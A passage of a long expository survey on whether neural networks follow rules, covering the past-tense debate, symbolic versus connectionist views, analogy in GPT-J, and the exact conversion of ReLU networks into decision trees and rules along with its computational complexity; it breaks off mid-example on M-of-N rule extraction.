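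Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children's learning of the past tense can be explained without treating a rule as "anything more than a description of the language". They did not think linguists should give up rules, which they considered a fairly close description of what people do. They argued that a rule need not cause the behaviour it describes. In Quine's terms, the network's behaviour fits the rule but is not guided by it.

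### Pinker and Prince's objections

Two years later, Pinker and Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique. Connectionism is the approach of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. They warned that a network may follow rules even if none are visible in it, just as no rules are visible in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems. A network might be the hardware that runs a rule system, it might replace the rule system and leave rules as rough summaries of its behaviour, or it might lead to a new kind of symbolic theory. To decide between these possibilities, they examined what the past-tense network could and couldn't do.

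They counted 24 failures on the 72 regular test verbs, or 33%. This is a strict count, because it includes the 12 verbs for which the correct form was among the answers. Without those, the failure rate is 17%. The kinds of error are more revealing than the rate:

| Verb | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| *squat* | *squakt* |
| *mail* | *membled* |
| *tour* | *toureder* |
| *type* | *typeded* |
| *jump*, *pump*, *soak*, *warm*, *trail*, *glare* | none above the threshold |

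Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children also make mistakes with the past tense of unfamiliar verbs. In one study, children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children outgrow this difficulty, and that all adults know how to form the past tense of *soak*.

They blamed these errors on the network's lack of a variable. The rule "add *d* to the stem" has a slot that any stem can fill, so it works the same way whatever sounds the stem contains. The network had only learned responses to particular sound features, so it could give a bizarre answer, or none, for a verb that combined them in an unusual way. I think this is their most important objection, because it concerns what a rule is and not just how well one network performed.

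Several other objections concerned how the network coded words. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"), which contain the same triples of sounds, so the network coded them identically. *Slit* and *silt* share no triples, although they sound alike. The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as it could learn to leave words unchanged, but no human language has such a rule.

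Some problems came from treating the past tense in isolation. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same but have different past tenses, *rang* and *wrung*, and no system that receives only the sound can get both right. The three regular endings also appear in adjectives such as *hooked*, *horned* and *one-handed*, and a parallel set appears in plurals and possessives. Linguists explain all of these with the same few rules about which sounds can stand together. A separate network for each ending would have to learn the same pattern anew, and their agreement would be a coincidence.

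Pinker and Prince also objected to the training schedule. The dip in performance came just when the share of regular verbs rose from 20% to about 80%. In the speech of the children they examined, that share stayed near 50%.

Some of the network's successes, however, did not count against rules. Pinker and Prince sketched a rule learner that proposes many candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb matches it, and lets them compete to produce the answer. Such a learner can also overuse the regular ending for a while before settling down. Gradual learning and competition between answers are therefore compatible with rules, which weakens part of the case McClelland and Patterson later made for networks. They argued that symbolic rules should be acquired suddenly and that networks should learn gradually, and reported that real learning is gradual. Their other contrast is harder to explain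 with a rule that has an open slot, because people's inflection of regular verbs is sensitive to a verb's sound and meaning, and such a rule uses neither.

### A better network, thirty years later

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, examined how many of these objections apply to more modern networks. They used an encoder-decoder, in which one recurrent network (a network with loops) reads the stem one sound at a time and another produces the past tense the same way. This design preserves the order of the sounds, so it avoids the problems with triples.

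The network was trained on about 80% of a set of 4,039 verbs. On regular verbs it had never seen, it was correct 98.9% of the time, or 99.7% if it also learned other verb forms. On unseen irregular verbs it was correct only 28.6% of the time, but people also tend to treat unfamiliar verbs as regular. All its errors on irregular verbs came from treating them as regular, as in *throwed*, and it produced no blends like *ated*. A rule-learning program scored 100% on the unseen regular verbs but got every irregular verb wrong, including those in its training data.

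Much of the 1986 network's poor performance was therefore due to its design, and other networks need not perform as poorly. Pinker and Prince's point about *ring* and *wring* still holds, because the new network also received only sounds. It is less clear whether that network had learned anything like a variable. Kirov and Cotterell set the question of rules aside. They were willing to call any system rule-governed if it picks up systematic patterns, and they considered the network's internal computations opaque.

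The network made few errors on regular verbs, but some of them changed the stem's vowel. It gave *thun* as the past tense of *thin* and *drooled* as the past tense of *drawl*. A rule that copies the stem and adds an ending cannot produce these errors. So even at 99% accuracy, the network does not seem to have been copying the stem into a slot as Pinker and Prince had in mind, at least not every time.

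It was also a less convincing model of people than its accuracy suggests. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, compared its answers for invented verbs with those of human speakers. The match varied between training runs, and even the combined results of many runs fitted the human data less well than an older rule-based model did. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, had already concluded that it was unclear who "won" the original debate.

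### Soft constraints and approximate rules

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) keeps both descriptions by assigning them to different levels. At the lower level, a network consists of numbers that influence one another. Each connection acts as a soft constraint. A positive weight between two units, for example, favours having both on, but stronger influences can override it. The network moves toward a state that satisfies as many of these constraints as possible, with stronger constraints counting for more. At the higher level, the outcome can look as if the network had applied hard rules one after another.

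One of Smolensky's examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance increases. It contained no statement of Ohm's law, but its answers obeyed the law when the question was well posed and it had plenty of time. With contradictory information or too little time, it still gave an answer that satisfied many of the constraints, while a strict rule system might give none.

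Smolensky compared the relation between symbolic rules and the numerical description of a network to the relation between Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws describe a thrown ball extremely well, even though its particles obey quantum mechanics. But the laws are approximations, and they fail outside a certain range. On this account, symbolic rules are also real regularities with a limited range, and the numerical description is more accurate.

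Pinker and Prince observed that nobody regards a computer program as an approximate description of a computer. The program and the circuits are both exact descriptions at different levels. If a trained network is hardware for a rule system, some rule description in terms of words and stems should hold exactly. If Smolensky is right instead, every such description will fail somewhere. High fidelity on ordinary inputs does not show which view is right, because an approximation can also be excellent there. Unusual inputs and errors such as *thun* are more informative.

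Smolensky proposed that most skilled behaviour doesn't work by following explicit rules, but he accepted that people do sometimes follow them. Someone who works through a physics problem by consulting an equation is following a rule in Quine's demanding sense. Written rules are useful because a beginner with no experience can use them, and because they let different people reach the same conclusion and check each other's work.

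### Systematic thought and the classical reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), defended the classical view with an argument from systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical view explains this easily, because it holds that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. But if a network has one unit for the first thought and another for the second, nothing about the units links them, and we could easily build a network that had only one of the two.

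Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds are always systematic. Training a network to handle both thoughts does not explain this, because the network could also be trained to handle only one. They concluded that connectionist networks without structured representations leave systematicity unexplained. Networks that have such representations, and operate on them according to their structure, would in their view merely show how a brain might implement a classical machine.

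As an argument about minds, this depends on how systematic people are. For trained networks, it is better to treat systematicity as something to test. The 1986 network clearly lacked it. It could add the regular ending to hundreds of verbs but produced no past tense for *jump*. The 2018 network came much closer, although it had no built-in slot for stems. High systematicity therefore doesn't require a designer to build in classical structure, but a network might acquire such structure through training, and we can't tell from its outputs alone whether it has.

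Fodor and Pylyshyn also denied that a classical machine has to store its rules. A pocket calculator can add because of how its circuits work, without storing instructions for addition as data. The machine must explicitly contain only the symbols it operates on. Aizawa later drew the same distinction between governing and explicit rules. The past-tense network, which has no stored rules, is therefore evidence against the explicit inaccessible rule view, but a classical theorist can still accept rules that exist only in the wiring. The real disagreement is over whether the network has structured symbols and whether its operations depend on their structure.

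### Representations without rules

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson agreed that thought uses structured representations but denied that exceptionless rules, stated in terms of those representations, determine which thought comes next. For example, the generalisation that a thirsty person who sees water will drink it fails if the person is fasting, suspects the water is dirty or is saving it for someone else, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. Horgan and Tienson thought that connectionism could explain such open-ended exceptions. The units in a network obey exact numerical rules, but those rules are about weights and activity, not thirst or water.

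In the 1994 paper, Aizawa developed the objection that rules for the units seem to imply rules for the representations. The unit-level rules determine which pattern of activity follows which. If we also know what each pattern represents, we can work out which representation follows which. Horgan and Tienson had tried to block this inference, but Aizawa argued that it could be made to work and that their view was therefore inconsistent with connectionism.

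Suppose patterns *p* and *q* both represent A, but *p* leads to B and *q* leads to C. The rule "A leads to B or C" has no exceptions but doesn't predict which one follows. The rule "A leads to B when it takes the form *p*" does predict the outcome, but only by mentioning the units again. So whether the network has exceptionless rules depends partly on what vocabulary we allow. Horgan and Tienson's argument is strongest if a rule must be short and use only everyday concepts. If any condition is allowed, Kleene's result implies that a finite, deterministic network has an exceptionless table.

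*Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (Piccinini, 2008) argues that neural networks fall into three groups. Some compute in the classical way, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates. Others compute in a non-classical way, and still others do not compute in the computer scientist's sense. Piccinini thought brains might well belong to this last group. McCulloch-Pitts nets belong to the first group because they consist of logic gates. But their success guarantees nothing about networks with graded activity, so whether a network follows rules may depend on the network.

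### Rules or analogies in a language model

If a network doesn't use a rule to handle a new word, it might use analogy, treating the word like similar words in its training data. For highly regular patterns, the two accounts predict the same answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a less regular pattern, how English forms nouns from adjectives with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either suffix.

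They studied GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. For each of the four adjective endings, they generated 50 adjectives that never occur in that text, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and used 12 prompts to test which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. They then fitted two simpler models to the relevant words in the same text. The rule model infers general rules from pairs of words and applies the most reliable one that matches. The analogy model stores all the examples and chooses the ending whose examples are most similar overall to the new word. Each model had two versions, one that counted every distinct word once (types) and one that counted every occurrence (tokens), which gives common words more influence.

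The table shows how often each version chose the same noun as GPT-J, which is a measure of fidelity.

| Adjective ending | Training nouns in *-ity* / *-ness* | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
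| *-ous* | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

As expected, the models perform about equally well on the regular endings. The token-based analogy model does best on the variable ones. For the invented word *pepulative*, the rule model predicts *-ity* because it is the most reliable ending after *-tive*. The token-based analogy model predicts *-ness*, largely because of close neighbours such as *manipulativeness*, which occurs 1,544 times in the training text, while *manipulativity* occurs 26 times. GPT-J also predicts *-ness*.

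The advantage is modest, though. For *-ive*, the difference between the best analogy model and the best rule model is not statistically significant. Even the best model disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten of the variable words, compared with five in ten for guessing. These results support analogy over one particular way of learning rules, but they don't show that GPT-J works like the analogy model internally.

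Hofmann and colleagues ran a second test to check whether GPT-J uses rules for regular words and analogy for the rest. If a rule produces all nouns in *-ishness*, a particular noun's frequency in training should not matter. They took nouns for which only one of the two forms occurs in the training text and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that form. The preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for those that occur at most ten times. This held for every adjective ending they tested, including the most regular, and for every prompt. They concluded that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

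The result is good evidence that GPT-J retains information about individual regular words, which counts against theories in which only exceptions are memorized. The stronger conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a network could combine a general tendency toward *-ness* after *-ish* with a memory of each noun. Such a network would also be more confident about frequent nouns, even though something very like a rule contributed to every answer.

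People don't clearly follow rules here either. When 22 English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the type-based analogy model matched their majority choices best, at 76% for *-ive* and 64% for *-ous*. GPT-J matched only 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a later and larger model, only 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the gap to people generalising from the number of different words that show a pattern, while these language models are influenced by how often individual words occur.

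### Tacit knowledge

Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for the middle ground between storing a rule and merely fitting it. Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, illustrated it with a language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned all 100 sentences separately, while another learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, so Quine's problem seems to return. But if the second speaker forgets what a name means, they should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first speaker could lose any one of those sentences alone.

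Martin Davies later developed this idea into a requirement of causal systematicity. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if the same internal state helps to cause every input-to-output step that the rule covers. The system need not contain a statement of the rule. Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can meet his conditions.

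The toy unit with the exception shows why the answer may be a matter of degree. The weight from input 8 resembles the common cause that Davies requires, because it contributes to all nine patterns in which the rule switches output 7 on. If we set this weight to zero, though, the unit still comes on for five of the nine, since the weights from inputs 1 and 4 are enough. A larger network could divide the computation much further, as language models seem to do when they combine many partial heuristics in arithmetic. The comparison of rules and analogies in GPT-J used only the model's outputs, so it does not show whether a common internal state produces all the nouns in *-ishness*.

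## Can every trained network be rewritten exactly as rules, and how long would they be?

Even the best simple model of GPT-J's word choices often differed from GPT-J on the less regular endings. Some set of rules would match it every time, because every network that runs on a computer can be described exactly in rules. For several common designs, a mechanical procedure can produce that description. But the description is usually enormous, and finding a shorter one, or even checking a proposed rule, can take too long to be practical.

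### From units to formulas and trees

McCulloch and Pitts's equation (1) from 1943 needs only a small change to describe a threshold unit with yes-or-no inputs. An input with a negative weight helps switch the unit on when that input is off, so it appears in the DNF as "not *x*". Substituting the units' formulas into one another then gives a formula for the whole network, as it did for McCulloch and Pitts.

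A ReLU unit's output is graded, so a formula about on and off can't fully describe it. But the unit is always either on, when it passes its total through, or off, when it outputs zero. The two-unit network for the absolute value is therefore equivalent to a decision tree with a single test, which returns *x* if *x* is positive and −*x* otherwise.

The same idea works for larger networks. Write the totals of the first hidden layer as *W*₁*x* + *b*₁, where *W*₁ holds the weights and *b*₁ the biases. Suppose we know which units are on, and let *A* be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of these units and a 0 for the others. The layer's output is then *A*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), and the totals in the next layer are

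*W*₂*A*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*W*₂*AW*₁)*x* + (*W*₂*Ab*₁ + *b*₂).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. So once we know the state of every unit in the first layer, we can tell whether a unit in the second layer is on by testing a weighted sum of the inputs. We can repeat this for each later layer.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turned this into an algorithm. The tree tests the state of one unit at a time, starting with the first layer, and each test splits every branch in two. At the end of a branch, the state of every hidden unit is known, and the network's output is a fixed linear formula. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, had already published an exact conversion for ReLU networks. Aytekin extended the idea to recurrent networks by treating each time step as another layer.

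Aytekin also claims the result for any activation function, but this is true only if the tree can have infinitely many branches. The slope of a smooth function such as the sigmoid changes continuously, so even a single unit would need infinitely many. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result" and suggests replacing the smooth curve with a few straight pieces, but then the tree is no longer exact.

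### A network that squares numbers

One of Aytekin's examples is a network trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden units of a type that multiplies negative totals by 0.3 instead of turning them into 0. Four units with two modes each give a tree with 16 endings, but most of these are impossible to reach. For example, after a "yes" to "is *x* below −1.16?", the answer to "is *x* below 0.32?" can't be "no". Removing the impossible branches leaves five:

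| Input *x* | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

This table shows rule extraction at its best, because it makes the network's errors easy to see. The network has not learned that a number and its negative have the same square, since it gives 0.64 for 1 and 0.88 for −1. For inputs around 0.11 it gives about −0.23, although no square is negative. Far outside the training range, it gives about 32 as the square of 10.

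The table does not show how the network gets these answers. The full tree has one level of questions for each hidden unit, so every path through it records which mode each unit is in. The shortened tree does not keep this record. It also takes less computation, with an average of two multiplications and additions per answer, while the network always needs 16. As with the formulas of 1943, a simplified description that gives the same outputs no longer describes the steps that produced them.

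The five lines differ from ordinary rules because they give the output as a function of the input. An ordinary rule only puts the output in some fixed range, as in "if *x* is above 1, the output is at least 0.6". Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that no finite set of ordinary rules can completely determine the numerical output of a ReLU network, unless the output is constant. In the proof, Wurm finds a small box of inputs where the output varies but each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly within the box gives a different network. Every output it gives in the box is one the original network also gives there, so it obeys the same rules. A network that sorts its inputs into classes avoids this problem because it has only finitely many possible answers.

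### Any network as a table

Networks with smooth units also have an exact description when they run on a real computer, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. With ten inputs of 32 bits each, there are at most 2³²⁰ different combinations of input values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. If the network always gives the same output for the same combination, we could in principle run it on every combination and write one rule for each.

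Such a table would even reproduce the computer's rounding errors, which the trees don't quite do because multiplying the weights together in advance changes the rounding. But the table would have far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, and every rule would include every input, even the irrelevant ones. The table shows that an exact description exists, but we couldn't use it to learn anything about the network.

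### Counting the rules

Even a single unit can have a very long formula. For example, a unit with 21 yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 11 computes the majority vote of its inputs. We can describe it with one M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Here, the output is "yes" if at least 11 of the 21 inputs are "yes".

Now try to write the unit as a DNF, and take any vote with exactly 11 yeses. At least one term of the formula must be true of this vote. If that term left out one of the 11 yeses, it would still be true after that voter switched to "no", when the correct answer is "no". The term must therefore mention all 11, and it can't be true of any other vote with exactly 11 yeses. Every such vote needs its own term, and the number of ways to choose 11 voters from 21 is

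21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716.

Parity needs even longer rules. The parity of *n* inputs is "yes" if an odd number of them are on. Switching any one input changes the answer, so a term that left out an input would be true in some cases where the answer is "no". Each term must therefore mention every input, and so covers only one case. Half of the 2ⁿ cases are odd, so the DNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or 1,048,576 for 21 inputs. A network can compute the parity of 21 inputs with 21 hidden threshold units. The first comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. With output weights of +1, −1, +1 and so on, the total is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are.

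These counts depend on which kinds of rules are allowed. If we also allow rules of the form "exactly M of N", as Wurm does, parity on 21 inputs needs only 11 rules, one for each odd M from 1 to 21. A finite automaton that reads the inputs one by one needs just two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". A huge DNF therefore shows only that a network has no short description in that form. Another form may give a short description, but for a trained network nobody knows in advance which one would.

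### Counting the regions of a ReLU network

The natural measure for a ReLU network is its number of activation patterns, the combinations of on and off units that can occur. A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and one output unit has 241 parameters. Each hidden unit has ten weights and a bias, which makes 220, and the output unit has another 20 weights and a bias.

Twenty units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of on and off, but some are geometrically impossible. Each unit switches at a flat boundary where its total is 0. This boundary is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so three units sharing the same two inputs can produce at most seven of their eight combinations.

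To count the regions in general, add the boundaries one at a time. The earlier boundaries cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. If *R*(*m*, *n*) is the largest number of regions for *m* boundaries and *n* inputs, then

*R*(*m*, *n*) = *R*(*m* − 1, *n*) + *R*(*m* − 1, *n* − 1).

The solution is the number of ways to choose at most *n* of the *m* boundaries. For 20 boundaries and ten inputs, this is

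1 + 20 + 190 + … + 184,756 = 616,666.

Each region has its own linear formula with ten weights and a constant, so writing them all out takes about 6.8 million numbers, compared with 241 for the network. The network is much shorter because its regions share units. A unit's boundary runs across the whole input space and borders many regions, while the tree has to repeat the unit's test on many branches. *Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, shows that *M* neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings, if each question in the tree may test a weighted sum.

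### How many regions do networks have in practice?

The maximum of 616,666 regions is also the normal number. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that a single hidden layer with random weights and biases has exactly this many. It would have fewer only if the boundaries lined up in a special way, such as being parallel.

In deeper networks, the boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick showed that typical networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. For a network with *N* units, *n* inputs and random weights, they proved that the average number of regions in a given volume of input space is at most proportional to (*TN*)ⁿ/*n*!, provided that *N* is at least *n*. The constant *T* depends on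 how steeply the units respond and how their biases are spread, but depth does not appear in the formula.

Their explanation is that a unit creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. To do this, its total must cross 0 many times, which requires either very large weights or very well coordinated ones. Random weights rarely have this property, and training doesn't seem to produce it easily.

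The theorem doesn't guarantee that *T* stays small during training, so they also counted regions in experiments. For networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, they counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The number in a slice began near *N*²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data. They then trained a network with 96 hidden units to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task where more regions should help. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training raised the number by only a small factor.

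This helps exact rules only when there are few inputs, because the number of inputs is the exponent. With 96 units, the estimate *N*ⁿ/*n*! rises from 4,608 for two inputs to about 18 trillion for ten. An image of a handwritten digit has hundreds of pixels, more than the network has units, so the theorem's limit becomes proportional to 2ᴺ, which excludes almost nothing. Although such deep networks have surprisingly few regions, they can still have far too many to list.

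### Building only the branches in use

Most of these regions never receive an input. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in an algorithm called RENTT, which runs the training data through the network, records which activation patterns occur, and builds only those branches. The tree therefore can't have more leaves than there are training examples, however many regions the network has.

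They compared RENTT with the 2020 algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues on three small classification datasets. The older algorithm's running time grew roughly as the 19th power of the number of hidden units, and RENTT's as a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, they estimated that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and the older algorithm around 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and they expected difficulties with tasks such as image recognition.

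The smaller tree matches the network exactly on any input that follows one of its branches. For an input with a new activation pattern, it gives no output until someone adds the missing branch. It therefore describes the network on familiar data, but people often most want to know what a network will do on unfamiliar data. The tree is also hard to read, since each question tests a weighted sum of potentially all the inputs. Monke and colleagues call their trees "possibly too complex to understand" and use them mainly to calculate how much each input contributes to an output.

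### Checking a proposed rule

One could propose a single useful rule and check whether it always holds, rather than list everything a network does. Any counterexample can be very hard to find. Wurm proved that checking a rule for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true.

The comparison is with the satisfiability problem. Given a formula such as

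(*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and …,

is there some choice of true and false for the letters that makes the whole formula true? Anyone can quickly check a proposed choice, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. ("Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.)

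Wurm's proof turns any such formula into a network and a rule. It uses a function *f* that is 0 below 0, equal to its input between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. A few ReLU units can compute *f*. The network then has these parts:

1. Each letter becomes an input *x* between 0 and 1. One unit computes *f*(2*x* − 1), which stands for the letter being true, and another computes *f*(1 − 2*x*), which stands for it being false. At most one of the two is above 0.
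2. Each bracket becomes a unit that adds up its three parts and applies *f*. It can be above 0 only if at least one part is.
3. With *q* brackets, the output is ReLU(sum of the brackets − (*q* − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every bracket equals 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. If some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, setting the inputs to 1 for true and 0 for false makes the output 1 and breaks the rule. Conversely, if some input breaks the rule, counting each letter as true when its input is above one half, and false otherwise, satisfies the formula. A quick method for checking rules on every network would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

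Checking a rule is no harder than this, even though the inputs are real numbers. To show that a rule fails, it is enough to list which units are on and which of the rule's conditions hold at the counterexample. The list reduces the question to a set of linear inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. The hard part is, in effect, choosing the right activation pattern.

If the common belief about satisfiability is right, Wurm's result means that no checker can always be both correct and fast. Testing a rule on a sample of inputs is fast, for example, but can miss a counterexample. The result does not show that networks lack true rules, or that a particular rule is hard to check on a particular network. The network built from the formula is designed to be difficult, and a trained one may be much easier. With 20 hidden units and ten inputs, a computer could look for a counterexample in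 each of the 616,666 regions. Thrun's proofs for the robot arm had already verified extracted rules in the 1990s, although Wurm writes that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had attempted this before.

### Finding the smallest set of rules

Wurm's construction also shows why the shortest exact description is hard to find. Suppose the network answers "yes" when its output reaches 1. Its shortest description is then "always no" if and only if nothing satisfies the formula. Anyone who could always find the smallest set of rules quickly could therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, by checking whether those rules amount to "always no".

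According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that in many cases both extracting rules from a trained network and learning them directly from data are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability. Training a network first therefore doesn't generally avoid the difficulty of finding good rules, but the result doesn't show that networks are a worse source of rules than data. The result also concerns the time needed to find rules, not their length. For example, the majority unit has a very long DNF, but we can write down its terms without any search because we know the unit's structure.

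### Explaining a single decision

Often a person only wants to know why the network made one decision. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine an automatic system that rejects a journal article. One explanation might be that the article has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such article regardless of its content. They call this a sufficient reason, meaning a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. It is a strictly true rule, chosen to cover the case at hand.

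They studied how hard it is to answer four questions about a model with yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" again means the time to answer grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | One threshold unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
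| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* values? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many true/false assignments satisfy a formula. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with one search nested inside another, and researchers believe it is harder than NP. Finding the shortest sufficient reason has this form because it requires searching through the possible reasons and, for each one, through all the inputs that might refute it.

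For a single threshold unit, the shortest reason is easy to find. We take the inputs in order of how strongly they push toward the decision, and stop when the rest can no longer reverse it. The unit in the section on McCulloch and Pitts has weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 4. When all four inputs are on, the first contributes only 3, which isn't enough, but the first and second together contribute 5, so these two are a shortest sufficient reason.

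Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is NP-complete, which is more surprising because people usually consider trees easy to read. The path through a tree gives a sufficient reason, but it may include questions that don't affect the output. Converting a network into a tree to use the fast methods for trees doesn't help much, because those methods are fast relative to the size of the tree, which may be exponentially larger than the network.

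Barceló and colleagues conclude that trees and single units are easier to interpret than ReLU networks in a precise sense that agrees with common opinion, but they don't claim that this sense is the right definition of interpretability. They note that their analysis concerns the hardest cases, and that future work should look for what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

### How far exact explanations reach

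An exact rule for one decision of a ReLU network is easy to get if it doesn't have to be short. Running the network once shows which hidden units are on for that input. Multiplying out the weights with those units on and the rest off gives a linear formula, which holds for the whole region of inputs that produce the same pattern. Each unit's state gives one inequality, and together these inequalities define the region. The rule consists of the inequalities as conditions and the formula as the result. For a network with a million hidden units, it has up to a million conditions and may apply to only a tiny region.

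In 2025, Monke and colleagues calculated exact input contributions from such formulas. Most of their networks had 12 hidden units, and the largest in this part of the study had 96. The team also used the exact trees to test three popular methods that estimate the importance of each input. Since a network and its tree give the same outputs, the estimates for the two should agree. On several classification tasks, the estimates differed by more than 200% of their average size, although the team notes that many near-zero scores may have inflated this figure.

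Finding a sufficient reason from which no single value can be removed is simpler than finding the shortest one. The search starts with all the input values and removes them one at a time, putting a value back if the remaining ones no longer guarantee the decision. This takes one check per input, though a shorter reason may still exist. Each check is an instance of the co-NP-complete problem in the table, so the time it takes depends on how well a solver handles that particular network. *Hard to Explain* (2024) cites a 2023 paper by Bassan and Katz that relaxes the goal further, to approximately minimal explanations of neural networks.

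A better solver can find a short reason for a decision only if one exists. If 14 of 21 voters say yes, any 11 of those yes votes are a sufficient reason for the majority's decision, even though the full DNF has 352,716 terms. Every sufficient reason for parity on the same inputs contains all 21 values, because changing any one of them would reverse the answer.

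## How are rules extracted from feedforward networks, and how faithful are they?

Exact rules for a whole network are usually too long to read, and the shortest exact rules are too hard to find, so practical methods produce approximate rules. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) analysed 132 methods for extracting rules and similar descriptions from networks and other opaque models. Many of these methods are for feedforward networks, where signals pass from input to output without loops, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of those suit only networks with few layers. The main approaches are decompositional methods, such as the M-of-N algorithm from the 1990s, which work through a network unit by unit, and pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN from the same decade, which use only the network's outputs.

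### From weights to an M-of-N rule

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, made rule extraction easier by starting with networks that already had a readable structure. They took rules from the scientific literature and built a network with a unit for each term in them. They gave large weights to the connections specified by the rules and small weights to the others, so that training could bring in further inputs. They then trained the network on examples and turned it back into rules. The extraction method assumes that each unit's output is close to 0 or 1, and that each unit roughly keeps its original meaning, so that the extracted rules can reuse the original names.

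The obvious way to get rules from a unit is to search for every set of inputs that is enough to switch it on. But the number of sets doubles with each extra input, so programs have to limit the search. A 1988 program by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one output unit. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many rules found this way were variations on one M-of-N rule, so they designed an algorithm that looks for M-of-N rules directly.

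Suppose a unit has six yes-or-no inputs and comes on when its total exceeds 6.95. The weights are made up for this example:

| Input | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ | *x*₅ | *x*₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Any two of the first three inputs are enough. So is *x*₁ or *x*₂ together with all three small inputs, which gives 7.1 or 7.0. With *x*₃ instead, the total is only 6.9 and the unit stays off. Its exact formula is therefore

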